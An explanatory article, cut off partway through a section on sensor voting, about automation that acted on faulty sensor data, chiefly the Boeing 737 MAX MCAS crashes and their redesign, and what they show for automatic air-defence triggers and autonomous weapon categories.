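# Aviation automation that failed on faulty sensor data, and what it shows about automatic military triggers

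## Automatic triggers and the two ways they go wrong

Airliners, warships and missile batteries carry equipment that acts automatically when sensors report danger. Software may push an aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall, or launch an interceptor at what radar shows as an incoming missile. Engineers automate these actions because some emergencies unfold faster than people can react. The equipment works much of the time, but it has also contributed to disasters, including the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In each case, software acted on false readings from a single sensor.

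The same problem arises in each setting. When a reading looks like an emergency, it may be true, the sensor may be broken, or an enemy may have forged the signal. Either a person decides at the time whether to act on it, or engineers decided years earlier when they coded the rules. The hardest cases are anomalous inputs, which are readings that do not fit the other evidence because of a fault, a rare real event or deception.

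### The chain from sensor to action

An automatic trigger is code that starts a physical action when sensor readings meet a set condition. It is a narrow kind of automation, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines in *Automation* (2003) as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do.

An automatic trigger works in steps. A sensor measures something, and a check tests whether the reading is plausible, for instance by comparing it with a second sensor's reading. If the accepted reading meets a set condition, the machine acts. A person may be able to interrupt before or during the action. Designers can leave out some of these steps, and the check is easy to omit because the system works without it until a sensor fails.

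Human factors researchers make a similar division between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and notes that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, if a machine does all the sensing and a person still chooses the action, that person now watches a screen instead of the sky.

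### An aircraft example: stall and the vane

A wing produces lift by meeting the oncoming air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical point, past which the air stops flowing smoothly over the top of the wing and lift falls. This is a stall, and it can happen while the engines are running normally. The angle of attack depends on the aircraft's direction of motion as well as where its nose points. An aircraft that is sinking fast can have its nose level and still meet the air at a steep angle, because the air is coming from below.

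Student pilots often learn to avoid stalls by watching their speed. In its *Instrument Flying Handbook Addendum* (2015), the FAA warned against relying on this, because the published stall speed holds only at one weight and in steady, coordinated flight. An aeroplane can stall at any speed. If a pilot pulls up sharply at high speed, the wing can pass its critical angle of attack while the airspeed reading still looks safe.

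This is why measuring the angle directly is useful. Jets usually do this with a vane on the outside of the aircraft, which AOPA, a US association of pilots and aircraft owners, describes as a small airfoil that pivots to line up with the airflow. Airspeed, the aircraft's attitude and the placing of the vane can all distort the reading. Onboard computers correct for the common errors and also use the reading to calculate other values. A Boeing engineering manager explains in Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) that a faulty vane can corrupt the airspeed and altitude that the pilots see, along with the data going to the flight controls. A pilot who uses those instruments to check for a fault may therefore be relying on the same faulty vane.

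The 737 MAX software that acted on the vanes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. In its original form the chain ran as follows:

- **Sensor:** one vane, although the aircraft carried two.
- **Check:** none between the two vanes.
- **Rule:** at a high angle of attack, move the nose down.
- **Action:** turn the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose drops.
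- **Interruption:** the pilots could turn the stabiliser back with switches, but the logic then reset and could act again.

The FAA (2020) ordered changes because a single erroneously high reading could cause repeated nose-down movement. Its later review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue, the reset as the second, and MCAS's authority over the stabiliser as the third. Authority means how far, how fast and how often automation may move the controls without consent. The three faults were at different points in the chain and made each other worse, since a bad reading matters less if the resulting action is small and happens once.

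### An air defence example

A missile battery such as the American Patriot has the same links but much less time. Radar detects an object and a computer tracks it. The system can also check whether an aircraft is friendly by sending a radio query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer. The rule compares the object's speed, height and course with those of a missile. The action is the launch of an interceptor, which an operator at a console can approve or stop, depending on the mode the crew has chosen.

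Speed is the main argument for letting the machine fire. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay in Technology and Society by a robotics professor who had flown fighters for the US Navy, estimates that even someone paying perfect attention takes about half a second to act on a problem after seeing it. A missile travelling at a kilometre a second covers 500 metres in that time, and weighing the evidence would add to the delay. A large salvo makes the task harder because one operator may face many tracks at once.

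Air defence also has to deal with adversaries who try to fool its sensors. Ice or a bird may disable an airliner's vane, but normally nobody is trying to deceive it. The definition of weapon failure in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) lists jamming, spoofing and decoys alongside coding errors and malfunctions.

### False activation and false rejection

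In a false activation, the logic acts when the condition it was built to respond to is absent, as when MCAS pushes down the nose of an aircraft that is nowhere near a stall. In a false rejection, the logic discards a true reading or a correct command as an error, as when an air-defense battery treats a real missile as radar clutter.

Moving a threshold makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common. For example, a hypothetical sensor's readings might follow a bell curve centered on 6 on ordinary occasions and on 12 in a real emergency, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The trigger acts on any reading above the threshold.

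| Threshold | False activations per 100 ordinary occasions | False rejections per 100 real emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.9 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 30.9 |

The two curves overlap, so no threshold removes both errors. A better sensor can reduce both at once. If the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, a threshold of 9 gives a rate of about one in 700 for each type of error.

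The problem is harder when real emergencies are rare, because even a small error rate can then mean that most activations are false. Suppose that one occasion in a thousand is a real emergency and the threshold is 10. In a thousand occasions, the trigger will on average act falsely about 23 times and correctly less than once.

Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm from each error. If *p* is the probability that the emergency is real, *M* the harm from ignoring a real one and *F* the harm from acting on a false one, acting does less expected harm when

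*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If ignoring a real emergency is a hundred times worse than acting on a false one, the trigger should act once the probability of an emergency reaches about 1 percent. If the two are equally bad, it should act only when an emergency is more likely than not. An airliner's crew can often lower the nose themselves if the software does not act, which reduces *M*. If a battery does not fire at a real missile, there may be no second chance to stop it.

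The arithmetic assumes ordinary scatter in the readings, but a broken sensor's errors don't follow that pattern. A bent or jammed vane can report an angle far beyond any sensible threshold for the whole flight. Raising the threshold would do little good in that case, but checking the reading against independent evidence helps.

Official US weapons policy openly accepts a trade-off between unintended engagements and missed threats. The Department of Defense tells designers to minimise failures, but adds that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives. The department gives no figure for "acceptable" and addresses missed threats only indirectly, through those objectives.

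### Two kinds of veto

Here, a veto is coded logic refusing an input, either a sensor reading or a human command. The consequences differ a good deal depending on which it refuses.

The repaired MCAS ignores the vanes if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, according to *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, from the car and transport site Jalopnik. This threshold involves a similar trade-off. A smaller one would discard good data whenever the vanes differed for harmless reasons, and a larger one would let the software use a vane that was moderately wrong.

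Airbus flight computers can override a pilot's command. If a pilot pulls the stick fully back while the automation is working normally, the computers keep the angle of attack from exceeding a set maximum, which protects a frightened pilot from stalling the aircraft. This protection depends on the computers having the right angle. If they accept a false reading and refuse a pilot's command because of it, the result is a false rejection of the human, which the pilot cannot prevent by flying correctly.

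The Department of Defense requires that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the intended time and area either terminate it or obtain further input from the operator. This gives the software something close to a veto, since it can stop an attack that a person authorised, but the limits it applies fit that person's intentions. Few people would object, partly because stopping is usually the safer course for an attacking weapon. The rule would be much harder to accept for an interceptor defending a ship.

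### Three roles for a person

People can approve each action a trigger takes, supervise the system with the power to stop it, or have no role once the system is on. Military writers call these being in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to three US categories of weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Under the directive, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon, but a person can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department exempts supervised weapons from its extra round of senior approval when they are used for local defence of manned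 bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption applies only if the targets are objects rather than people.

Requiring a person's approval does not eliminate false activations. In 1994, US F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on the surveillance aircraft overhead had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. The essay in Technology and Society cites an investigation that found 130 human errors behind the shootdown.

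Supervision has a different weakness, because it works only if the supervisor can understand the problem before the harm is done. John McDermid, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, argued in the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019) that MCAS was in effect autonomous, since it made decisions about stall without involving the pilots. To take over, he wrote, pilots need knowledge and time. The pilots in the first crash were nominally supervising MCAS and had a means of stopping it, but they did not know it existed. An operator at a radar console may have the opposite problem, with excellent training but only a few seconds to use it.

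The role also depends as much on orders as on engineering. Noah Tan's July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly run a whole mission on their own. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to strike. A commander could change that without modifying the hardware.

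These categories are under revision. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and no replacement appears to have been published by the start of December. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the new version to cover software that picks targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. Their proposal fits the idea of a chain, because the sensor, the rule and the action may now be in three different machines, and a definition based on the machine that acts can miss where the choice is made.

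### Coded rules and learned classifiers

An engineer writes a fixed coded rule as an explicit condition, such as "if the angle exceeds this value, move the stabiliser by that much." Another engineer can read the rule, trace why it fired and predict what it will do with any input. Nobody can read a learned classifier's rule this way. Developers show a program many examples, such as pictures of tanks and of buses, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them well. It usually produces a score, and somebody still has to choose the score at which the machine acts, so the trade-off between false activation and false rejection remains.

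The essay in Technology and Society similarly distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, from autonomous ones, which choose under uncertainty. It classes Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome as mainly automated. Its main objection to learned vision was brittleness. A program that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions failed when they appeared at odd angles, as vehicles on a battlefield often do. That was in 2019, and image recognition has improved greatly since. The testing problem has been more persistent, and the Department of Defense requires new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

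A system can be autonomous without machine learning. Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters without an operator in the early 1990s, long before modern machine learning, because radars emit a signal that a fixed rule can recognise. The accidents and false alarms examined here also mostly involve fixed rules. MCAS worked as programmed, but its programmers had given it no way to check the sensor reading it relied on.

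## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation acting on one faulty sensor

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more economical version of the previous generation, the 737 NG. Much of the saving came from larger engines, which Boeing had to mount higher and further forward than the old ones. This made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow in a few unusual situations, when the aircraft was close to a stall or in a very tight turn. The rules require a firm pull there so that a pilot cannot drift towards a stall without noticing the effort.

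Manufacturers decide how to meet such rules, and Boeing chose software. At high angles of attack, MCAS turned the stabiliser to push the nose down, so a pilot had to pull harder to keep the nose up. Its purpose was to make the control column feel right, although people often call it an anti-stall system. The FAA and Boeing later tested the aircraft's stall behaviour with MCAS on and off, and the aircraft met the rules both ways. Losing MCAS for a flight therefore does very little harm.

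Boeing also wanted the MAX to feel like the NG so that airlines could move their pilots from one to the other with little retraining.

### How the original version worked

MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) were fully retracted, and the angle-of-attack reading exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. That reading came from a single vane, on the same side of the aircraft as whichever of the two flight control computers was active.

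The stabiliser then moved at 0.27 degrees a second. At high speed, where a small movement has a large effect, it moved only slightly. At low speed it could move up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds.

Pilots could interrupt this with the electric trim switches under their thumbs, which drive the same motor. Trimming sets the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the controls. Pilots could also cut power to the motor with two cutout switches on the centre console. On the NG, one of these switches stopped the automation and left the thumb switches working. On the MAX, either one disabled both the automation and the thumb switches, so pilots then had to turn the stabiliser with a hand-cranked wheel.

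Earlier 737s had another safeguard. If the stabiliser ran away, pulling the column the other way stopped the motor. Boeing bypassed this safeguard for MCAS because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back on the column.

The most damaging feature was that the logic reset each time a pilot used the thumb switch and let go. If the reading was still high five seconds later, it moved the nose down again. Each movement started from wherever the stabiliser then was, and nothing limited the total. The logic would have moved the nose down only once if the pilot had never touched the switch, but using it was the natural way to correct the movement.

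If a vane is stuck at a high reading at low speed, MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down. With the flaps up, the thumb switch moves it back at only about 0.2 degrees a second, so undoing this takes around 12 seconds. A pilot who holds the switch for six seconds recovers 1.2 degrees and is left 1.3 degrees out of trim. Five seconds after the release, MCAS adds another 2.5 degrees, for a total of 3.8. The column controls only the elevator, a hinged surface on the back of the stabiliser, and if the stabiliser moves far enough, the elevator is too weak to hold the nose up.

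### The flight that landed

Both Lion Air flights used the same aircraft, which the airline had received in August 2018. Details of the flights come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Speed and altitude warnings had been appearing on the captain's display since a flight from Tianjin, China, and on 28 October engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. An American shop had repaired the replacement sensor but mis-calibrated it, so it read 21 degrees too high. KNKT could not establish that the engineers had properly done the installation test, which would have revealed the error.

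That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta as flight 43. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for the rest of the flight. A message then showed that the two airspeed readings disagreed. The captain compared both displays with the standby instruments, concluded that the left one was wrong and gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were working correctly.

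After the crew retracted the flaps, they noticed that the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down whenever the first officer stopped trimming up. After three of these movements, the first officer found the column too heavy to hold. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim motor. He turned the switches back on to see whether the fault had gone, found that it hadn't, and cut the power again. The crew flew to Jakarta trimming by hand. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit, so three people could work on the problem.

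In the maintenance log, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that gives the controls their feel, but he left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. Mechanics in Jakarta had no reason to suspect the new vane, so they worked on what he had reported, flushing the air-data system and cleaning an electrical plug.

### Lion Air 610

A different crew took off at about 6:20 the next morning. Again the left stick shaker went off and the airspeed readings disagreed. The captain kept flying, using the instruments on the side with the bad vane, and asked the first officer to run the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer had trouble finding it. Both pilots were also answering air traffic controllers and asking them for the aircraft's speed and altitude.

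When the flaps came up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds, and the captain trimmed the nose back up. The crew then extended the flaps again and the movements stopped, because MCAS activates only when the flaps are up. The pilots could not have known this because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals. When the crew retracted the flaps again, the movements returned.

Over the next several minutes the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and mostly kept the aircraft under control, but he did not use the cutout switches. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much he had been trimming to keep control. The first officer made much shorter corrections, MCAS acted again after each one, and within about a minute the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

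### Between the crashes

The FAA received the flight recorder data on 4 November, decided the next day that the danger required urgent action, and issued an emergency directive on 7 November. The directive ordered crews who met these symptoms to use the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with the cutout switches. Boeing's accompanying bulletin noted that pilots could use the electric switches to relieve the force on the column before cutting the power. Neither document named MCAS, though Boeing described it to airlines in a separate message a few days later.

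The safe landing of flight 43 strongly influenced this decision. The FAA concluded from it that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could work out the failure and deal with it using existing procedures. This evidence was weak, because flight 43 had three pilots in the cockpit and the next crew, with only two, had failed.

In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a software fix, the fault might cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA kept the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on the software, relying on the new instructions. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives published the estimate in December 2019.

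### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with a captain who had 8,122 flying hours and a first officer who had 361. The timings here come from the preliminary report that Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published that April.

Shortly after take-off, at 8:38 local time, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right vane's never exceeded 15.3. The left stick shaker started, and a caution light indicated a problem with the sensor heating. The captain tried several times to engage the autopilot, which stayed on for about half a minute and then disconnected. MCAS was inactive while the autopilot was on. By then the flaps were coming up.

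1. At 8:40:00 the stabiliser moved from 4.6 units to 2.1 over nine seconds. One unit is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down.
2. The captain trimmed up briefly, to 2.4 units. Five seconds after he released the switch, the stabiliser moved again and reached 0.4.
3. He then held the switch for about nine seconds, which brought it back to 2.3.
4. At 8:40:35 the first officer called for the cutout switches and the captain agreed. When MCAS next commanded movement, the stabiliser stayed where it was.

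The crew identified the fault and cut power to the stabiliser's electric trim about 35 seconds after the fault began. But the stabiliser was still 2.3 degrees from where it had started, and the engines remained near take-off power. The airspeed rose past the aircraft's limit. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. The faster an aircraft flies, the harder the air presses on a badly trimmed stabiliser, and the harder the trim wheel is to turn. For two and a half minutes both pilots pulled on their columns to keep the nose up.

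At 8:43:11 the flight recorder captured two short nose-up inputs from the thumb switches, which moved the stabiliser 0.2 units. The switches would have had no effect with the power off, so the crew had evidently turned it back on. Five seconds after these inputs, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down from 2.3 units to 1.0, and the aircraft dived into a field, killing all 157 people aboard.

| | Lion Air 43 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
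|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the left vane | 21° | 21° | About 59° |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Three | Two | Two |
| What they knew | Nothing about MCAS | Nothing about MCAS | Boeing and FAA instructions from November 2018 |
| Who flew | First officer, on the good side | Captain, then first officer | Captain, on the bad side |
| Cutout switches | Used, tested once, used again | Not used | Used, then evidently reversed |
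| Trim when the power went off | Manageable by hand | – | Badly nose-down |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed after about 11 minutes | Crashed after about 6 minutes |

For all three crews, the nose-down movement began after the noise and conflicting speeds had already taken up their attention. In the usual training exercise for a runaway stabiliser, the trim wheel spins continuously until someone stops it. MCAS instead ran for some seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and started again later. In normal manual flight, the older Speed Trim System also moves the stabiliser automatically, which turns the trim wheel, so a busy pilot could easily mistake the first MCAS movement for ordinary behaviour.

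### How Boeing classed the hazard

Before an airliner is certified, its maker lists what each function might do wrong and decides how bad the result would be. The FAA's guidance uses four classes of severity, which determine how rare the failure must be. The last column of the table shows what each limit means for an illustrative fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed rate per flight hour | At that rate, one event every |
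|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | Less than a month |
| Major | Clearly smaller safety margins, much more work | Up to 1 in 100,000 | 29 days |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope fully, a few deaths or serious injuries | Up to 1 in 10 million | 8 years |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | Up to 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it | 780 years |

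Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement as major in the normal range of flight, and as hazardous at the more extreme speeds and angles that airliners seldom reach. Only a catastrophic classification forbids a design in which one broken part produces the effect. So Boeing could use one vane and still meet the requirements, as long as the classification was right.

Boeing's classification of the failure as less than catastrophic was right only if the pilots corrected it. Boeing assumed that they would readily notice an unwanted movement, pull on the column, trim away the force at once, and follow the runaway-stabiliser checklist from memory if the movement continued. It allowed about four seconds for the first response, in line with FAA guidance. The failure is only an annoyance if the pilots respond quickly, but it can destroy the aircraft if their response is slow or partial. That outcome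 would make the failure catastrophic, and relying on a single vane would not have been acceptable for a failure in that class.

The stabiliser moves at 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who intervenes after four seconds has to deal with about 1.1 degrees of movement, and one who takes ten seconds has to deal with the full 2.5. Boeing had some evidence that four seconds was optimistic. The House committee's final report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded stabiliser movement and judged the result catastrophic.

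### How MCAS's authority grew

The first version of MCAS was much weaker. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. To activate, it also needed two signals from different sensors, a high angle of attack and a high g-force, so a faulty vane alone could not have set it off in level flight.

In early 2016, flight tests showed that the column was also too light when the aircraft approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this case. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. A slow approach to a stall happens at ordinary g-force, so Boeing also removed the high g-force condition for activating MCAS. The more powerful system then depended on one kind of reading, from one vane.

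Boeing reviewed the hazard class after the change and kept it, reasoning that a larger movement at low speed was no more dangerous than a small one at high speed. This comparison is fair for single movements, but it did not account for several in a row. Boeing also assumed that the pilots would respond to each movement with the same competence.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. An international panel of regulators had found in October 2019 that Boeing passed on information about MCAS in fragments to groups that were not in contact with each other, so nobody at the FAA was in a good position to see all of it.

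### What the NTSB found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations because the aircraft was American, examined the assumption about pilots in recommendations it issued in September 2019. Boeing had tested the failure by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have done. It had not simulated the broken vane that would cause the movement, so the pilots had no stick shaker, disagreeing airspeeds or other warnings to distract them from the stabiliser.

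The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. The crews on the three flights reacted differently from one another, and none did what Boeing had assumed. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure would produce, and to develop better ways of predicting how ordinary pilots behave.

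The finding is about a test that separated one symptom from its cause, and is not a broader claim that pilots can't handle a runaway stabiliser. When one bad reading feeds several systems, they all go wrong together, and the crew receives several urgent and misleading messages just when the designers are counting on a quick diagnosis.

### The warning that did not work

The MAX was supposed to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" whenever its two vanes gave different readings, which would have alerted the crews to the vane problem. Because of a software error, this worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, and neither crew that crashed saw the message. Boeing's engineers had found the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update.

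In a May 2019 statement, Boeing described the alert as supplemental information and said it had never been considered a safety feature on commercial jets (ASDNews, 2019). KNKT, however, listed the missing alert as a contributing factor, reasoning that the first Lion Air crew could have written the message down, which would have given mechanics in Jakarta a reason to check the sensor. The alert might have done little for the pilots in the air, who already had many warnings, but it could have kept the aircraft on the ground the next morning.

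### Who was to blame

KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, named nine contributing factors for flight 610. They included Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, the lack of guidance on MCAS, problems with repair, installation and log-keeping, and the crew's handling of the emergency. The pilots' weaknesses in flying by hand, using checklists and communicating had shown up earlier in training. KNKT also acknowledged that Boeing's assumptions followed the accepted industry guidelines of the time. Boeing's assessment therefore looks less like one company's lapse, and other manufacturers may have made the same mistake.

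The Ethiopian investigation was more disputed. In its final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigation bureau named repeated, uncommanded nose-down movements by MCAS, set off by a false reading, as the most probable cause, and described the situation as unrecoverable. In published comments, the NTSB accepted that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but wrote that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures available, and that the airline had failed to prepare its pilots for them. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, also thought the report contained too little about the crew. It noted that before MCAS first acted, the pilots did not carry out the procedure for unreliable airspeed and tried to engage the autopilot instead.

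The Ethiopian bureau and the NTSB also disagreed about why the vane failed. The bureau blamed electrical faults that it traced to poor production quality. The NTSB concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had torn the vane off. The sudden jump in the reading to 74.5 degrees and the simultaneous heating fault fit a broken vane well. The cause affects who is responsible for the sensor failure, but it doesn't change the assessment of MCAS. Birds hit aircraft regularly, and a system that can repeatedly push the nose down has to tolerate the loss of a vane for any reason.

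There is evidence on both sides about whether the crew was at fault. The pilots of flight 302 left the engines near take-off power and did not trim fully before cutting the stabiliser motor, although Boeing's bulletin had suggested doing so. If they had reduced power and trimmed fully, they could probably have flown the aircraft by hand. But they had also taken the main step in the FAA's directive within 35 seconds, with the stick shaker going, and by then the stabiliser had moved too far for them to correct with the wheel. The instruction to trim first was in a note, which described it as something crews could do.

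In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, attributed the crashes to a chain of events and suggested that the pilots had not completely followed procedures. But in November 2021 the company accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in lawsuits brought by the victims' families.

In a January 2021 agreement that deferred a criminal fraud charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training-requirements group about the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. Boeing had a financial stake in the training decision because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator sessions.

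Crew performance probably decided which of the three flights survived. But the crews only had this problem because one vane could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and a designer can change that far more reliably than an airline can guarantee that every pilot will respond calmly and correctly. The FAA eventually required changes that would make it matter much less how quickly the pilots reacted.

### The redesign

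The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. Boeing kept MCAS because without it or a similar system the aircraft would still not meet the rules on column feel. The changes limit when MCAS can act and what it can do.

MCAS now reads both vanes and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. According to the FAA, Boeing based that limit on the sensors' normal tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The errors on the accident flights, 21 and about 59 degrees, were far beyond it. With only two vanes, the software cannot identify the faulty one, as it might with three, but it doesn't need to, because the aircraft flies acceptably without MCAS. For the same reason, switching MCAS off when the data are good does little harm.

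As a second check, MCAS now responds only if the reading goes from low to high after the aircraft is in manual flight with the flaps up. A vane that has read high since take-off does not meet this condition, so it could not trigger the new version even if the comparison failed.

MCAS can also act only once for each high-angle event. If a pilot uses the thumb switch, the movement pauses, and afterwards it can continue only up to what remained of the original amount. MCAS cannot activate again until the reading has fallen well below the threshold. Its total movement of the stabiliser is also capped, so that the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone.

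These measures overlap on purpose. If both vanes gave the same false high reading, the comparison would not detect the error, but the system would move the stabilizer only once, and the pilots could counteract that movement.

The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, not just of MCAS, safe flight must not depend on "the timeliness of the flightcrew performing a non-normal procedure". Reviewers had found an extremely unlikely fault inside a flight control computer that could also move the stabiliser, and that pilots would have had to catch quickly. To meet this condition, Boeing made the two computers check each other's trim commands, so that either can stop a false one. Without that condition, the old design would have passed on the ground that a trained crew would respond in time.

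The condition applies to the stabiliser on the MAX and is not a general regulation. Airliner certification still relies on prompt action by the crew in many other emergencies, such as an engine failure on take-off, partly because pilots regularly rehearse engine failures and know what they look like.

Pilots still have to respond when a vane fails. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, the FAA required special training before pilots could return to the MAX, and the disagreement alert now works on every aircraft. Airlines also had to test each vane with a fixture that holds it at known angles. But a single bad vane could still set off the stall warning on its own side, leaving the stick shaker running for the whole flight.

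### The 737 MAX 10 and the retrofit

Europe's aviation safety agency asked Boeing to further improve the reliability of the angle-of-attack data. According to Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates*, this request was not a condition for flying again. Canada required a way to silence a false stick shaker warning, on the grounds that the constant noise and vibration affect a crew's ability to keep flying safely.

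Boeing combined its fixes in the 737 MAX 10, the largest version. The aircraft's enhanced angle-of-attack system checks whether each vane is behaving as a working vane should at that point in the flight. As the nose rises during take-off, the vane should swing briefly to a high value, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A vane struck by a bird may jump to a very high value and lose the current that keeps it free of ice. If a vane fails any of five such checks, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value. The pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message that identifies the left or right vane.

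The earlier fix could only detect that the vanes disagreed. These checks can identify which vane to distrust, and they protect the airspeed and altitude displays as well as MCAS. They also closely match the faults in the two accidents. A vane reading 21 degrees too high would not settle near zero after take-off, and the Ethiopian vane's jump, together with its heating fault, resembles the bird-strike pattern. If a false reading still gets through, the pilots can pull a new switch to stop the stick shaker.

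Boeing engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and MAX and found that the new checks would have caught every vane failure. This is strong evidence that the checks miss few faults, although the engineers already knew about the failures when they ran the comparison. Boeing has not published how often the software rejects a healthy vane. Such errors matter more here than they did for MCAS, because other systems use the same data.

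Accounts differ on how the system works. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* described it as a third source of angle-of-attack data, and Congress called it "synthetic", which suggests a value calculated from other instruments. In June 2026, Boeing's engineers instead described it as a set of monitors on the two existing vanes.

Congress made the upgrade compulsory in December 2022 as part of a compromise. An earlier law would have required the MAX 7 and MAX 10 to have a modern crew-alerting system, which sorts warnings by urgency, if the FAA had not certified them by that month. Congress dropped that requirement and instead required the vane safeguard and the silencing switch on every MAX, at Boeing's expense. This left the older cockpit layout in place, although the NTSB had found that too many simultaneous alerts were part of the problem. The two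 additions should at least reduce the false alerts that a failed vane produces.

The FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest version, on 3 August 2026, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerting (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reported that the MAX 10 was the first airliner to go through the full requirements of a law Congress passed in 2020, after the crashes. Those requirements include stricter safety assessments and more attention to human factors. Boeing expected to begin deliveries within months.

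The MAX 10's approval also triggered deadlines for the other models. From October 2027 the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any new MAX without the two enhancements, and from October 2029 nobody may operate an older one that lacks them. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) committed the agency to approving the design changes on the other models and then monitoring Boeing and US airlines. According to the FAA's December 2025 notice to operators, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, airlines should expect instructions for installing the hardware after the MAX 10's certification.

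*Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* reported that Boeing was already building new aircraft with the necessary wiring. Until airlines finish the retrofit, much of the MAX fleet will keep flying with the 2020 software, which stops MCAS when the vanes disagree but leaves the crew to work out which vane has failed.

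## Checking sensors against each other, and why agreement can mislead

Airbus airliners carry three angle-of-attack vanes, while the 737 MAX has two. Two vanes are enough to detect a disagreement, but with three, the flight control computers can discard a reading that strays from the other two and continue with the pair that agrees. Engineers call this voting. Some voting systems take the middle of the three values.

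Voting among three sensors works well when one breaks. But if two break in the same way, their wrong readings form the majority, and the computers can discard the only correct one. This happened on two Airbus airliners, in 2008 and 2014.

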